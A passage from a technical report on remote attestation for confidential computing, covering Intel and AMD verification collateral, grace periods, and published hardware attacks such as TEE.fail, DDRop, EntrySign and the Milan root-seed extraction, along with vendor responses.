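| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In early December 2026, a clinic that uses the default table will therefore accept a server without the TDX fixes that Intel disclosed in February. With a table cached just before the changeover, the clinic could keep accepting that server until March 2027, about 13 months after disclosure. Intel said in an August 2026 advisory that it plans more fixes through another TCB recovery for its Xeon 6 processors.

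### How verifiers learned to tell the tables apart

The longer delay created a problem for clinics that get collateral from the operator. Jethro Beekman of Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, explained in *Act now* (2025) that several tables signed by Intel could be valid at the same time, and that a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not tell which was newest. An operator who had not installed a fix could supply an older table, and its server would pass.

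This mattered little when valid tables were at most six weeks apart. Intel then kept an outdated table valid for up to six months after its March 2024 recovery, and set a 12-month period for its November 2024 recovery. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. According to Beekman's post of 20 May 2025, Intel fixed it that April.

Scott_R_Intel, another forum moderator, confirms the change in an undated notice, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. Every TCB recovery has a number, which also appears in its version table. Intel now publishes a list of the recent numbers, which Beekman says is also signed under Intel's root. The clinic can compare the number in the operator's table with the list and reject any table older than its policy allows. It can also request the table for a particular recovery between the standard and early ones, which helps if its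 operator has installed one fix but not the next.

The fix protects only verifiers that check the number. Beekman, whose company had already added the check to its own products, urged everyone else to add it or ask their provider about it.

### How long fixes take to arrive

Judging a reasonable grace period requires knowing how long fixes take to reach machines. The best evidence comes from the SoK paper *SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues. On the SGX machines they studied, a microcode fix had to arrive in an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. Windows could load the same microcode, but too late during start-up to raise the security version number, so the machine would still report itself as out of date.

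The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 of which were the first fix for a particular SGX flaw on a particular device. They then measured the time since each of six flaws was publicly disclosed.

HP had the shortest median delay, at 25 days, and Lenovo the longest, at 125. The median across manufacturers was 52 days. The true delays were probably longer, because the calculation assumed that every product that could get a fix had one by the end of the survey. It also could not measure when owners installed the updates, and many home computer owners never do.

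These figures justify some grace period, but Intel's default is seven times the median delay. Some fixes now reach servers faster because Intel has added ways for an operating system to install certain SGX fixes and raise the version number without a new BIOS. Operators can also update the TDX module while a server runs, if their hypervisor supports it. Cloud companies still have to test each update and install it across a large fleet, so a particular provider's delay could be much longer or shorter than 52 days.

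### Two systems exposed during the delay

Van Schaik and colleagues also broke into two commercial systems. One of them, Secret Network, is a blockchain that keeps users' transactions private by processing them inside SGX enclaves. All of its enclaves share one secret, the consensus seed, from which they derive their decryption keys. When a new machine joins, existing machines check its attestation and send it the seed.

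On 9 August 2022 Intel disclosed flaws that let an attacker read data from enclaves. Two months later, affected machines still had the status "trusted", which Intel planned to change by 7 March 2023. Researchers registered a vulnerable server with a network that had used the same seed since launching in September 2020, received the seed and extracted it. With the seed they could decrypt the private state of every contract on the network, then worth about $150 million, though they tested this only on their own transactions. After they reported the attack, Intel moved the status change forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

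The other system was PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It used an enclave to protect the keys that decrypt films, but accepted machines that Intel reported as out of date. The researchers used an old, well-known attack to extract attestation keys from unpatched machines, then recovered the disc keys.

Secret Network relied on a status that Intel had not yet corrected. PowerDVD's maker had an accurate status but ignored it, presumably because it did not want to turn away paying customers who had never updated their BIOS. A shorter grace period would have helped only Secret Network. The researchers advise developers not to use one master key for everything, because some attackers will get in before enforcement begins. They also advise admitting only machines that developers have another reason to trust.

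### When the vendor's data is wrong or late

Errors in Intel's collateral can also make a safe machine look unsafe. After Intel updated its services in mid-May 2025, its tables wrongly listed a new BIOS as required for some machines that needed only a microcode update from the operating system. Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, called this an "implementation oversight" and said Intel would correct it for three processor families on 8 August and for others later. The error affected only verifiers that had asked for the newest table, so the most careful customers could have rejected correctly updated machines for nearly three months.

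Another problem arose that May because Intel's TCB signing certificate, issued on 21 May 2018, would expire on 21 May 2025. In *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, a post on Intel's forum, Kimura asked whether a replacement would arrive in time. Kimura's company, Datachain, checks the validity period of all its collateral. An Intel moderator replied that Intel had issued a new certificate that day, and Kimura confirmed that it worked.

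Datachain's service kept running, but a customer had to ask Intel about an expiry date that had been set seven years earlier. Without a replacement, every strict verifier would have had to reject the version tables for both SGX and TDX, and therefore reject every Intel machine, patched or not. Kimura also asked which date counts if the signing certificate expires before the table it signed, and whether Intel had a written policy on such expiries. The thread contains no answer. The safe choice is the earlier date, because a verifier should not rely on an expired certificate.

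### Refusing the machine or accepting old data

If the clinic cannot reach Intel, its verifier can use cached collateral until that collateral expires. A verifier that refreshes its collateral every day has about 29 days left when an outage begins, while one that waits until the expiry date to refresh may have none.

Once the collateral expires, the clinic must either refuse the server or accept old data. If it refuses, its program cannot get the decryption key after a restart, and doctors lose their drug checks even though the machine may be fine. If it accepts, the service keeps running, but the clinic may miss a revoked key or a newly disclosed flaw. Intel's verification library allows either choice, since it reports the expiry as a warning that the clinic's software can ignore.

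Accepting expired data is risky because the cloud operator may be the attacker. If the clinic runs its verifier in the same cloud, the operator can block the connection to Intel and keep the verifier using a table that predates the latest fix. A clinic that accepts expired data should set a firm limit of perhaps a few days and investigate any outage that does not affect other Intel customers.

Heavy traffic can also cut off access. Intel limits how often each subscriber may call its service, and all anonymous users share one limit. A clinic without its own subscription key could therefore lose access because of other users' requests. If requests exceed the limit, the service returns an error and the number of seconds to wait.

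### AMD and Nvidia

A verifier checking an AMD machine doesn't need as much fresh data, but it has to do more of the work itself. According to an IETF (the internet standards body) wiki page, AMD's Key Distribution System supplies all the certificates in the chain from a single global address. The operator can fetch a chip's certificate once after each firmware update and store it, so a short outage at AMD mainly affects new or newly updated servers. In one reported incident, the service returned a server error to correctly formed requests, and users could not get a device certificate for any machine they tried.

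Unlike Intel, AMD does not supply a signed table that gives every version a status, so the clinic has to read AMD's security bulletins and set its own minimum firmware versions. AMD therefore cannot impose a grace period on the clinic. But the clinic's minimums have no expiry date to prompt a review, so a neglected verifier could accept flawed firmware for years.

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks a GPU's report and returns a signed result. Customers can also run Nvidia's verification software themselves, but they still need reference measurements for the GPU's firmware and driver. They also normally ask Nvidia online whether the certificates are still valid. A clinic that uses an Nvidia GPU alongside an Intel processor may therefore have to stop work if either company's data becomes unavailable.

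### Hosted verifiers and local checking

The clinic can instead pay or trust a hosted verifier to collect the collateral, check the quote and return a signed token that the clinic's key service can read. Intel's own hosted verifier, Intel Trust Authority, became free in June 2025 for customers using TEEs on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud, according to Intel's release notes (2025). It can check Nvidia's H100 GPUs as well as Intel processors, but its support for AMD was still in preview.

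Intel's *Platform TCB*, part of the Trust Authority documentation, states that the service applies each new version table as soon as Intel publishes it. Intel's own verifier thus does not use the 12-month delay that other verifiers get by default. Since cloud providers need time to patch, the documentation also includes sample policies for accepting out-of-date machines. One accepts a machine for seven months from the date of its current version level. A machine at a level dated August 2025 would pass until March 2026, so if Intel published a new level in February, the operator would have about a month to install it.

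By default, Trust Authority issues a token even when the machine fails the customer's policy, and the token lists which policies matched. A key service that checked only whether the token was valid would give the clinic's key to a machine that had failed. Since April 2024, customers have been able to turn on an option that withholds the token unless every policy matches.

Microsoft Azure Attestation plays the same role for machines in Microsoft's cloud. It is convenient for Azure customers, but it makes Microsoft both the operator and the verifier. A clinic that adopted confidential computing to protect its records from Microsoft would be relying on Microsoft to verify the server. Trust Authority avoids this by separating the verifier from the cloud provider, but Intel is then judging its own chips. Either way, the clinic depends on one more signing key and one more online service. Google's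 security review of TDX 1.5 says that customers can delegate verification but "must ultimately own that decision".

If the clinic checks quotes locally, it controls the policy and the cache and doesn't reveal to any outside service when it starts a machine, but it still runs the vendor's verification code. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed that versions 1.14 to 1.23 of its verification software could omit security-relevant information. This appears to be a fault Intel had already described to customers, in which the library reported the right status but left out some security advisories that applied to the TDX module. A clinic that accepted out-of-date machines unless they had certain serious flaws could therefore have accepted a machine it meant to reject.

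Supporting several vendors adds to the code that the clinic has to trust. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, note that existing verifiers use a separate plug-in for each type of machine, and that each plug-in has to interpret data that an attacker may have written. A bug in one plug-in can compromise the checks for all the other types. Their design runs each plug-in in a sandbox, which adds less than three milliseconds to an AMD check if the verifier's host program speeds up the cryptography outside the sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage from a faulty plug-in, but the clinic still needs the vendor's certificates and has to trust each plug-in to interpret its own vendor's reports correctly.

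## When the attestations of a single machine can be forged

If the clinic accepts any genuine, up-to-date chip, a thief with one stolen device key can use an ordinary, unprotected computer to sign the report the clinic expects. Every check passes, so the clinic sends its decryption key to that computer, where the thief can read everything.

The key can come from any chip of an accepted model, not just the one in the clinic's server, so the thief could buy a second-hand server for the purpose. An outsider would still have to divert the clinic's traffic from its cloud company, though a dishonest employee of that company might do this easily. Some blockchain networks are more exposed because they admit any machine whose attestation passes, so the thief can simply apply to join.

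In autumn 2025, a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed two attacks that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from Intel servers. People who ran networks that relied on trusted execution had previously argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. One earlier estimate put the cost of tapping a server's memory at about $170,000.

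### WireTap and TEE.fail

Both attacks use an interposer, a small circuit that sits between the processor and a memory module. It copies the encrypted data that passes between them without changing it. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, but a TEE is supposed to protect against an attacker who does.

The times in this table come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain with TEEs.

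| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR5, its successor |
| Intel processors affected | Third-generation Xeon Scalable | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable, Xeon 6 |
| TEEs affected | SGX | SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP, with a different result |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
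| Intel key obtained | Attestation key | Provisioning certification key (PCK) |
| Result of checking a forged quote | Intel's verification library accepted it | "UpToDate", Intel's highest status |

According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the WireTap team extracted a machine's attestation key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained the PCK, which certifies attestation keys, by observing a single signing operation. One PCK was enough to forge quotes for both SGX and TDX.

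The team demonstrated this by forging a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, which still received the "UpToDate" status. The PCK came from a fully patched machine, so a strict policy on firmware versions would not have rejected the quote.

On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The key belonged to a program, not the chip, so a thief could not use it to forge AMD reports. The result is still serious for the clinic because its program creates a private key to receive the clinic's secret, and an operator who extracted that key could decrypt the message without forging anything. The researchers also presented an Nvidia GPU attestation from another computer as if it came from their own.

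### Why encrypted memory revealed the keys

Intel and AMD encrypt a server's memory with a method that takes in the key, the data and the physical address:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

Because the encryption depends on the address, the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

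Suppose the clinic's program uses one memory location to record whether the current patient is allergic to penicillin. Someone watching the memory bus sees one ciphertext for "yes" and another for "no". They cannot decrypt either, but if they know the answer for one patient, they can work it out for all the others.

A signing key leaks in much the same way. To compute a signature, a program processes a secret number in small pieces, repeatedly reading from a limited set of values. An observer who learns to recognise those values can reconstruct the secret number and then the key. Careful programmers already write cryptographic code so that its running time does not reveal secrets, but this does not hide the repeated values in memory.

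Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it also mixed in a value that changed with every write:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, changing value, data)

It could also detect when somebody had altered memory or put back an old copy. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A confidential virtual machine can easily need more than 512 MB.

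No update can restore what Intel removed, because the encryption engine is part of the processor's circuitry, and Intel has indicated that it cannot change the engine through microcode. Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued the older design, partly because of its performance, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

AMD offers a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. Customers can require it and, as Asad and colleagues explain, confirm in the attestation report that it is on. This blocks attacks in which malicious software watches the ciphertext, but an interposer reads the data directly from the bus, and the TEE.fail attack on AMD worked with the feature on.

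### One false node on Secret Network

In 2022, researchers had already used a flaw that Intel could patch to extract Secret Network's consensus seed, the master secret that its nodes share. The developers later added a way to replace the seed, described in Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation*.

Any new machine with a valid attestation still received Secret Network's seed. The WireTap team forged a quote for a machine without SGX protection and used it to apply to join Secret's test network, which sent back the seed. The researchers did not attack the main network, and Secret Network says they gave assurances that they had taken no confidential data from it.

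TEE.fail obtained the master key differently, without the PCK or a forged quote. The researchers ran a genuine Secret enclave and used the interposer to extract the private key it used to receive secrets from the network. After WireTap, Secret Network had said it was looking for ways to harden the two Intel enclaves that take part in signing quotes. TEE.fail showed that this would not have been enough, because an attacker can extract keys from the application's own enclave.

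Adding nodes makes a shared secret harder to protect, because one dishonest operator is enough to reveal it. If each of 100 nodes had an independent 1% chance of belonging to a dishonest operator, the chance of at least one dishonest operator would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Physical integrity* contrasts this with checking that a program gave the right answer. If many operators run the same program, extra operators make cheating harder, because one honest operator can notice that the results differ.

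Replacing the seed protects only later transactions. Anyone who copied the old seed can still decrypt whatever the network encrypted under it, because a blockchain's records are public and permanent.

### How the networks responded

Before the researchers published, Secret Network's version 1.22 upgrade stopped new nodes from joining, limited the network to a list of known machines and replaced the seed. The developers then planned to admit new nodes by a vote of the network's members, or without a vote if the node ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft can confirm that a machine is in one of its data centres. A genuine chip is no longer enough, and the network relies on its members or Microsoft to judge who physically controls the machine.

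Phala runs a cloud service and a blockchain network. On the day of the WireTap disclosure, it announced that it was shutting down its SGX machines and moving to TDX and Nvidia's confidential GPUs (Phala, 2025). It described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, TEE.fail broke TDX and demonstrated the attack on applications that used dstack, Phala's software toolkit.

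Phala was better protected by its admission policy, under which a restricted group of "gatekeepers" held the network's master key. Nobody new had joined the group since it was set up. After TEE.fail, Phala told its customers that they were safe because its servers were in guarded data centres and it kept a list of approved processors. It acknowledged that attestation does not prove where a machine is or who can touch it.

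Oasis, another privacy-focused blockchain, said the attacks had not affected it. Its most important keys were on machines with the older SGX design, whose memory encryption resists interposers. It also had defences that did not depend on the hardware:

- A machine needed the approval of the network's governance process to join the committee that manages the keys.
- A machine that ran private applications had to belong to a validator with at least 5 million of the network's tokens at stake.
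- The network regularly changed its transaction keys and erased the old ones, so a thief could not use a new key to read old transactions.
- Oasis could block individual processors.

Oasis had the best design of the three networks before the attacks, because an attacker with a forged quote would still have needed approval or a large deposit. A deposit makes an attack expensive but does not prevent it. Oasis also relies on older SGX machines, whose design Intel has discontinued.

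The TEE.fail team also attacked a copy of BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Flashbots, which helps develop BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had tested a laboratory copy and the live system restricted its operators to avoid physical attacks.

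According to *Physical integrity*, every network that published a response either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added some. The WireTap researchers had recommended such controls, advising networks not to admit arbitrary machines as trusted nodes. The advice is probably right, but following it gives up much of what these networks wanted from TEEs, which was to let strangers take part without anyone vouching for them.

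Automata has deployed software on 11 blockchains to check Intel quotes. The TEE.fail team got a forged quote past this software on a test network. Some applications built on Automata add their own lists of approved machines, but others may rely on the quote alone, which leaves them open to the same forgery.

### Revoking a stolen key

The TEE.fail team also built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its revocation list on 9 November 2025, and verifiers had to download the update before they could reject the bot's attestations.

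The researchers had bundled a sample verification tool with the bot, and Intel warned that this tool would keep accepting the forgeries because it used a saved copy of the old list. Customers who save the list face the same risk. If the clinic had downloaded its list just before the update and kept it for the full 30 days, it would have accepted the forgeries until 9 December, six weeks after the researchers disclosed the attack.

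Revocation also depends on the vendor finding out about the theft. Intel could do so easily in this case because the bot was public and its quotes identified the chip whose key it used. A criminal would more likely keep the key private and use it against a few chosen targets. Two machines presenting the same chip identity would be the obvious clue, but a thief could avoid that by leaving the real chip switched off. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a key to report it, but a verifier that receives a good forgery has little reason to suspect anything.

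Raising the security version number, the usual remedy for a leaked key, would help only if the thief no longer had the chip. A thief who still had it could install the update and extract the new key the same way. Verifiers that use Intel's default version table would also accept the old key for another 12 months.

A server's owner may also be a victim of key theft. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asked Intel in November 2025 how an owner could restore trust in a machine whose key somebody had extracted. Elod worried that the theft could happen months or years before the buyer installed the processor, for example if it was second-hand. Locking the server in a secure room would not undo such a theft. Elod asked whether Intel had a procedure for issuing a new key and how long it would take, but the thread shows no reply.

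*Physical integrity* mentions an SGX factory reset that gives a server a new platform identity. A multi-processor server's PCK comes from keys that its processors negotiate among themselves, so a reset might also replace a stolen PCK, but the owner would first need to know about the theft.

### DDRop and false measurements from a genuine key

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed an attack that does not require stealing a key. The parts for each interposer cost $159 when bought in sets of ten, excluding labour and research, and an attacker can install the device in minutes. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first interposer to interfere actively with DDR5 memory. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic and required attackers to slow the memory bus,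 whereas DDRop works at full speed.

The interposer can make a memory module ignore a write, so the old data stays in place. When the processor reads that location again, the old data decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. For example, if the clinic's program removes a former employee from its list of authorised users and the module ignores that write, the program will go on using the old list.

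On TDX, the researchers used this weakness to forge attestations. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software. They drop certain writes to gain access to the memory where Intel's TDX module keeps its record of that machine. They then replace the recorded measurement with the one the clinic expects and request an attestation report. The TDX module includes the false measurement in the report, and the signing enclaves produce a valid quote with their genuine keys.

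TDX has two modes for protecting memory integrity. In the default mode, the researchers could also attack another customer's virtual machine by switching it into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They could then restore the original data, and the victim's attestation would look unchanged. The optional mode uses stronger cryptographic checks and prevents this attack on other customers. It doesn't prevent the forged measurement, because there the attacker is altering the record of their own machine.

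DDRop can also disrupt AMD's confidential virtual machines, but the researchers forged attestations only on TDX. *Mior* (2026) describes a way to forge valid AMD reports with software alone.

Revocation can do little when no key has leaked. If somebody discovered the interposer, Intel could revoke the chip's certificate and stop forgeries from that machine. Unlike a stolen key, DDRop gives the attacker nothing to copy to other computers, but the attacker could move the interposer to another server within minutes. Intel would then have revoked a chip that would have produced accurate reports again once the interposer was gone. To rule out the attack through revocation alone, Intel would have to revoke the certificates of every affected chip.

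Without a hardware fix, the main defence is to control who can reach the machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a server is in a secure location, or accepting only processors that customers know to be in one. Either measure would stop a forger working at home, but not a technician who fits an interposer to an approved server, since that server's chip is on the list and its reports are valid.

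### Whether TEEs should resist physical attacks

The vendors do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the new research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Intel did not assign the attack a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities, so a company that relies on those numbers could easily have missed it.

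Chuang and colleagues cite Intel and AMD papers from 2020 to 2022 that disclaim full protection against an attacker with physical access, which supports the vendors' account of what they formally promised. The companies designed these TEEs for data centres and expected the operator to provide physical security.

The researchers answer that customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues say it is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider". Their attack needs one short visit to the server, and everything after that can be done in software. They suggest that a rogue technician or contractor could make the visit, someone could install the interposer during delivery, or a government could compel access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, likewise describes TEEs as separating the company that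 runs a chip from the company that secures it, so that the cloud provider cannot see the computation.

The researchers have the stronger argument. A cloud company employs both the administrators who run the hypervisor and the technicians who replace memory modules. A TEE that protects customers only from the administrators is still useful against hackers and employees without physical access, but it does not protect customers from the company as a whole. Customers could easily have thought that it did, given the Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 position on memory-bus attacks. The exclusion was also easier to accept when people believed such an attack cost $170,000.

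Physical security makes these attacks harder in a large data centre. *Physical integrity* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. Somebody would have to bring in the interposer, fit it to the right server and leave without a colleague noticing or reporting it. A clinic that rents from a major provider is therefore much safer than a network that accepts machines from strangers' homes.

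An ordinary TDX report does not show which kind of place the machine is in. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer points out that anyone could run it in a basement and produce a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. The clinic could tell the difference with a custody endorsement, a signed statement of who physically controls the machine, but the clinic would have to trust whoever signed it.

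Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, thinks it was a mistake to try to stop trusting the operator. In remarks quoted in the same survey, she argues that no security layer is unbreakable and that the technology's purpose is to make it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data. TEEs have a better chance of meeting this more modest aim, but it would not satisfy a clinic that adopted them because it did not trust its provider.

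## When one flaw exposes a whole processor generation

A technician with an interposer can attack only the servers within reach. A mistake in a chip's design affects many more servers, because every chip of a model has the same circuits and start-up code, and some models share secret keys. The clinic's safety then depends on whether the vendor can repair the flawed part, but vendors cannot replace code and keys built into the silicon.

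### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

Milan was AMD's first server generation with SEV-SNP. AMD gave it versioned keys so that a server with old firmware could not sign reports as if it were patched. This protection works only while the root seed stays secret. In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a way to extract the root seed using software alone.

Robert Buhren and colleagues had broken AMD's attestation twice before. In 2019 they took the unversioned key from AMD's earlier chips by installing old firmware, a weakness that versioned keys were meant to remove. In 2021 they also obtained the newer root seed by disturbing the secure processor's voltage so that it accepted firmware AMD had not signed. That attack required opening the server, and AMD excludes physical attacks from those SEV-SNP is designed to stop. Shen and Qin's attacker needs only control of the host's software and stored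 firmware, a level of access SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand.

The attack combines two weaknesses. The first, called MilanLaunchy, is in Milan's boot ROM, which checks AMD's signature on firmware while the firmware is still encrypted. The signature therefore does not guarantee what the firmware contains once decrypted. A separate check protects the decryption key, but it relies on a secret that is identical in every Milan chip. Anyone who extracts that secret from one chip can use it to run their own code on the secure processor of any other.

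The second weakness, BadFuse, is in the circuit that controls the fuses. The researchers confirmed that AMD's latch stops firmware from reading the root seed after start-up. But firmware could still write to the fuses holding it, which was enough to work out their contents. Shen and Qin could not tell whether AMD had left out write protection or built it and left it switched off.

Versioned keys no longer prove that a machine is patched once someone has the root seed. An operator could install firmware from 2021, extract the seed and sign a report listing whatever version the clinic requires, even one AMD has not released yet.

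The attacker has to repeat the extraction for every chip, but this gives the clinic little protection because its operator controls every server in the building.

### Why AMD did not issue a fix

AMD had disclosed the boot ROM flaw in 2021, without technical details. It could not correct the boot ROM, which is part of the chip, so it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the boot loader's security version number. Milan has no mechanism to block old boot loaders, and the old ones still carry valid AMD signatures, so an operator can go back to them at any time.

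Shen and Qin think AMD's 2021 remedy was sound against an operator who simply went back to the old boot loader. That operator would receive only the lowest seed and could not compute the keys of patched firmware. BadFuse defeats the remedy by letting an attacker who starts with the old boot loader obtain the seed for every version.

The researchers reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April AMD told them that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". AMD reasoned that BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which depends on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that is not possible on modern firmware, and does not mention the root seed.

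AMD's reasoning doesn't apply to the clinic, because the operator chooses the firmware and the clinic uses versioned attestation to catch an operator who chooses an old version. The reasoning would apply to a company that runs its own servers and wants to keep intruders out, since that company can keep its firmware up to date.

AMD has done more in response to an attack that it considers out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD says that the attack requires physical access and falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but it provides extra protection anyway. The most likely explanation for the difference is that AMD had no good remedy for Milan. It could revoke the certificates of all Milan chips, but that would also cut off honest operators and their customers.

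Most of the remedies Shen and Qin propose are for future chips. AMD could write-protect the fuses, or compute the device key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number. With the second change, altered firmware would produce the wrong key, but AMD could no longer sign with an older version's key after an update, and could not ship several releases under one version number.

For now, a clinic that does not trust its operator should require a processor generation newer than Milan. The Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin ran their experiments on only one Milan model, the EPYC 7413, so it is still unknown whether the newer chips' fuses have the same gap.

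AMD's Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors share Milan's boot ROM but have no versioned keys, so their owners cannot use attestation to check whether somebody tampered with the firmware before delivery. AMD recommends that owners turn on any protection their computer has against changes to its firmware storage.

### The wrapping key in Intel's Gemini Lake chips

In 2024, Mark Ermolov read two SGX root keys from a low-cost Intel processor, but he could not use them because they were encrypted under the processor's global wrapping key. On 31 March 2026, he announced that he had extracted this wrapping key from a Gemini Lake chip, which Intel sold under the Pentium Silver and Celeron names.

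An attacker who has the wrapping key and reads a chip's fuses can decrypt both of the chip's root keys, then forge attestation quotes that appear to come from the chip or try to decrypt data that an owner sealed to it.

The root keys still differ from chip to chip. To open someone else's sealed files, an attacker has to get hold of that person's computer and read its encrypted fuse values. Forging attestation quotes is easier, since the attacker can use their own chip.

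Intel (2026) says the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX. It adds that the researcher had physical access to computers that lacked recent security updates and a recommended setting that protects their firmware from changes. He had put them into a debugging state using vulnerabilities dating back to 2017, which Intel had already addressed.

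Those conditions limit attacks on other people's machines but not forgery. A forger working on their own computer has no reason to install the updates, and Intel cannot make the wrapping key secret again.

In April 2026, Intel revised an older advisory, Intel (2022), to cover the flaw. It rated the flaw medium severity, described it as the use of a default cryptographic key in hardware, and said it would provide no additional mitigations. Some of the affected chips had already reached the end of servicing. Intel later announced on its support forum "informational changes" to its certificate service for one of the two affected chip versions, so that the service refers customers to the advisory. Intel did not mention revoking any certificates in that announcement.

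A verifier can protect itself without Intel's help, because the certificate identifies the processor family and the verifier can refuse Gemini Lake. The clinic would lose nothing by doing so, since a cloud server is very unlikely to contain a cheap laptop chip. A network that admits volunteers' home computers would have to turn away some honest members if it did the same.

### EntrySign and AMD's microcode signatures

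A processor should accept new microcode only if its vendor signed it. AMD signs microcode with RSA, a public-key method, and each update comes with a public key. The processor compares the key's fingerprint with a stored value to make sure the key is AMD's, then uses the key to check the signature.

Google researchers found that the fingerprint was weak and named the flaw EntrySign. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026) explains that AMD computed the fingerprint with AES-CMAC, a function that is safe only while its key is secret. AMD used the same key across its processors. According to the researchers, the key in the Zen 1 to Zen 4 generations was an example key from the US standards agency's public description of the function. Anyone who knows the AES-CMAC key can create a different public key with the same fingerprint. The researchers could therefore sign their own microcode, and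 the processors accepted it as AMD's.

The attacker needs administrator rights on the server, which every operator has. AMD rated the flaw high severity in its bulletin and said it could compromise both the confidentiality and the integrity of a confidential virtual machine.

EntrySign and the boot ROM flaw in Milan have a common cause. In both cases AMD protected an important check with a symmetric key, which both creates and verifies the proof, and put that key in every chip. If the key leaks from one chip, an attacker can forge proofs that all of them accept. With an ordinary signature, the chip holds only the public key, which cannot be used to forge signatures.

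AMD fixed EntrySign fairly quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025), Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD fixed it on 17 December, and the companies waited until 3 February 2025 to publish so that customers had time to update. The faulty check is in the processor's permanent memory, so AMD had to work around it with new microcode and firmware that carry higher security version numbers. The clinic can confirm from the attestation report that a server has these updates, but on Milan, an operator who has extracted the root seed can forge that report.

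### Four attacks on AMD's Infinity Fabric

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips, joined by a network called Infinity Fabric. The network also carries data between the secure processor and main memory, where SEV-SNP keeps its table of page ownership. If the network delivers the secure processor's data to the wrong place, the table can be wrong even though the secure processor worked correctly.

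Researchers at ETH Zurich have found four ways to exploit this:

- Fabricked uses the motherboard's start-up firmware to divert the secure processor's writes, so the ownership table is never properly filled in.
- BreakFAST gets the secure processor, which has the highest privileges on the chip, to change the network's own settings.
- Staleus makes the secure processor read old data from memory while newer data is still in the main processor's caches.
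- Mior diverts the writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The card returns the right values if the secure processor reads them back, so start-up finishes without an error.

All four attacks let a malicious operator switch on debug mode in someone else's confidential virtual machine and read its memory. Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior also made the secure processor sign false attestation reports. None of the attacks involves tapping the memory bus or opening the chip.

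The researchers and AMD disagree about how practical the Staleus attack is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that exploitation depends on precise timing, while XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the researchers' own page, reports that the attack succeeded every time. AMD may be right about the mechanism, but precise timing is a weak defence if the researchers could reliably achieve it.

The dates below show how long each repair took. EntrySign is included for comparison.

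| Attack | Reported to AMD | Server fixes released to manufacturers | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign | 25 September 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 3 February 2025 |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | 26 September 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 12 May 2026 |
| Staleus | September 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
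| Mior | By August 2026 | SEV firmware on 12 August 2026, platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 |

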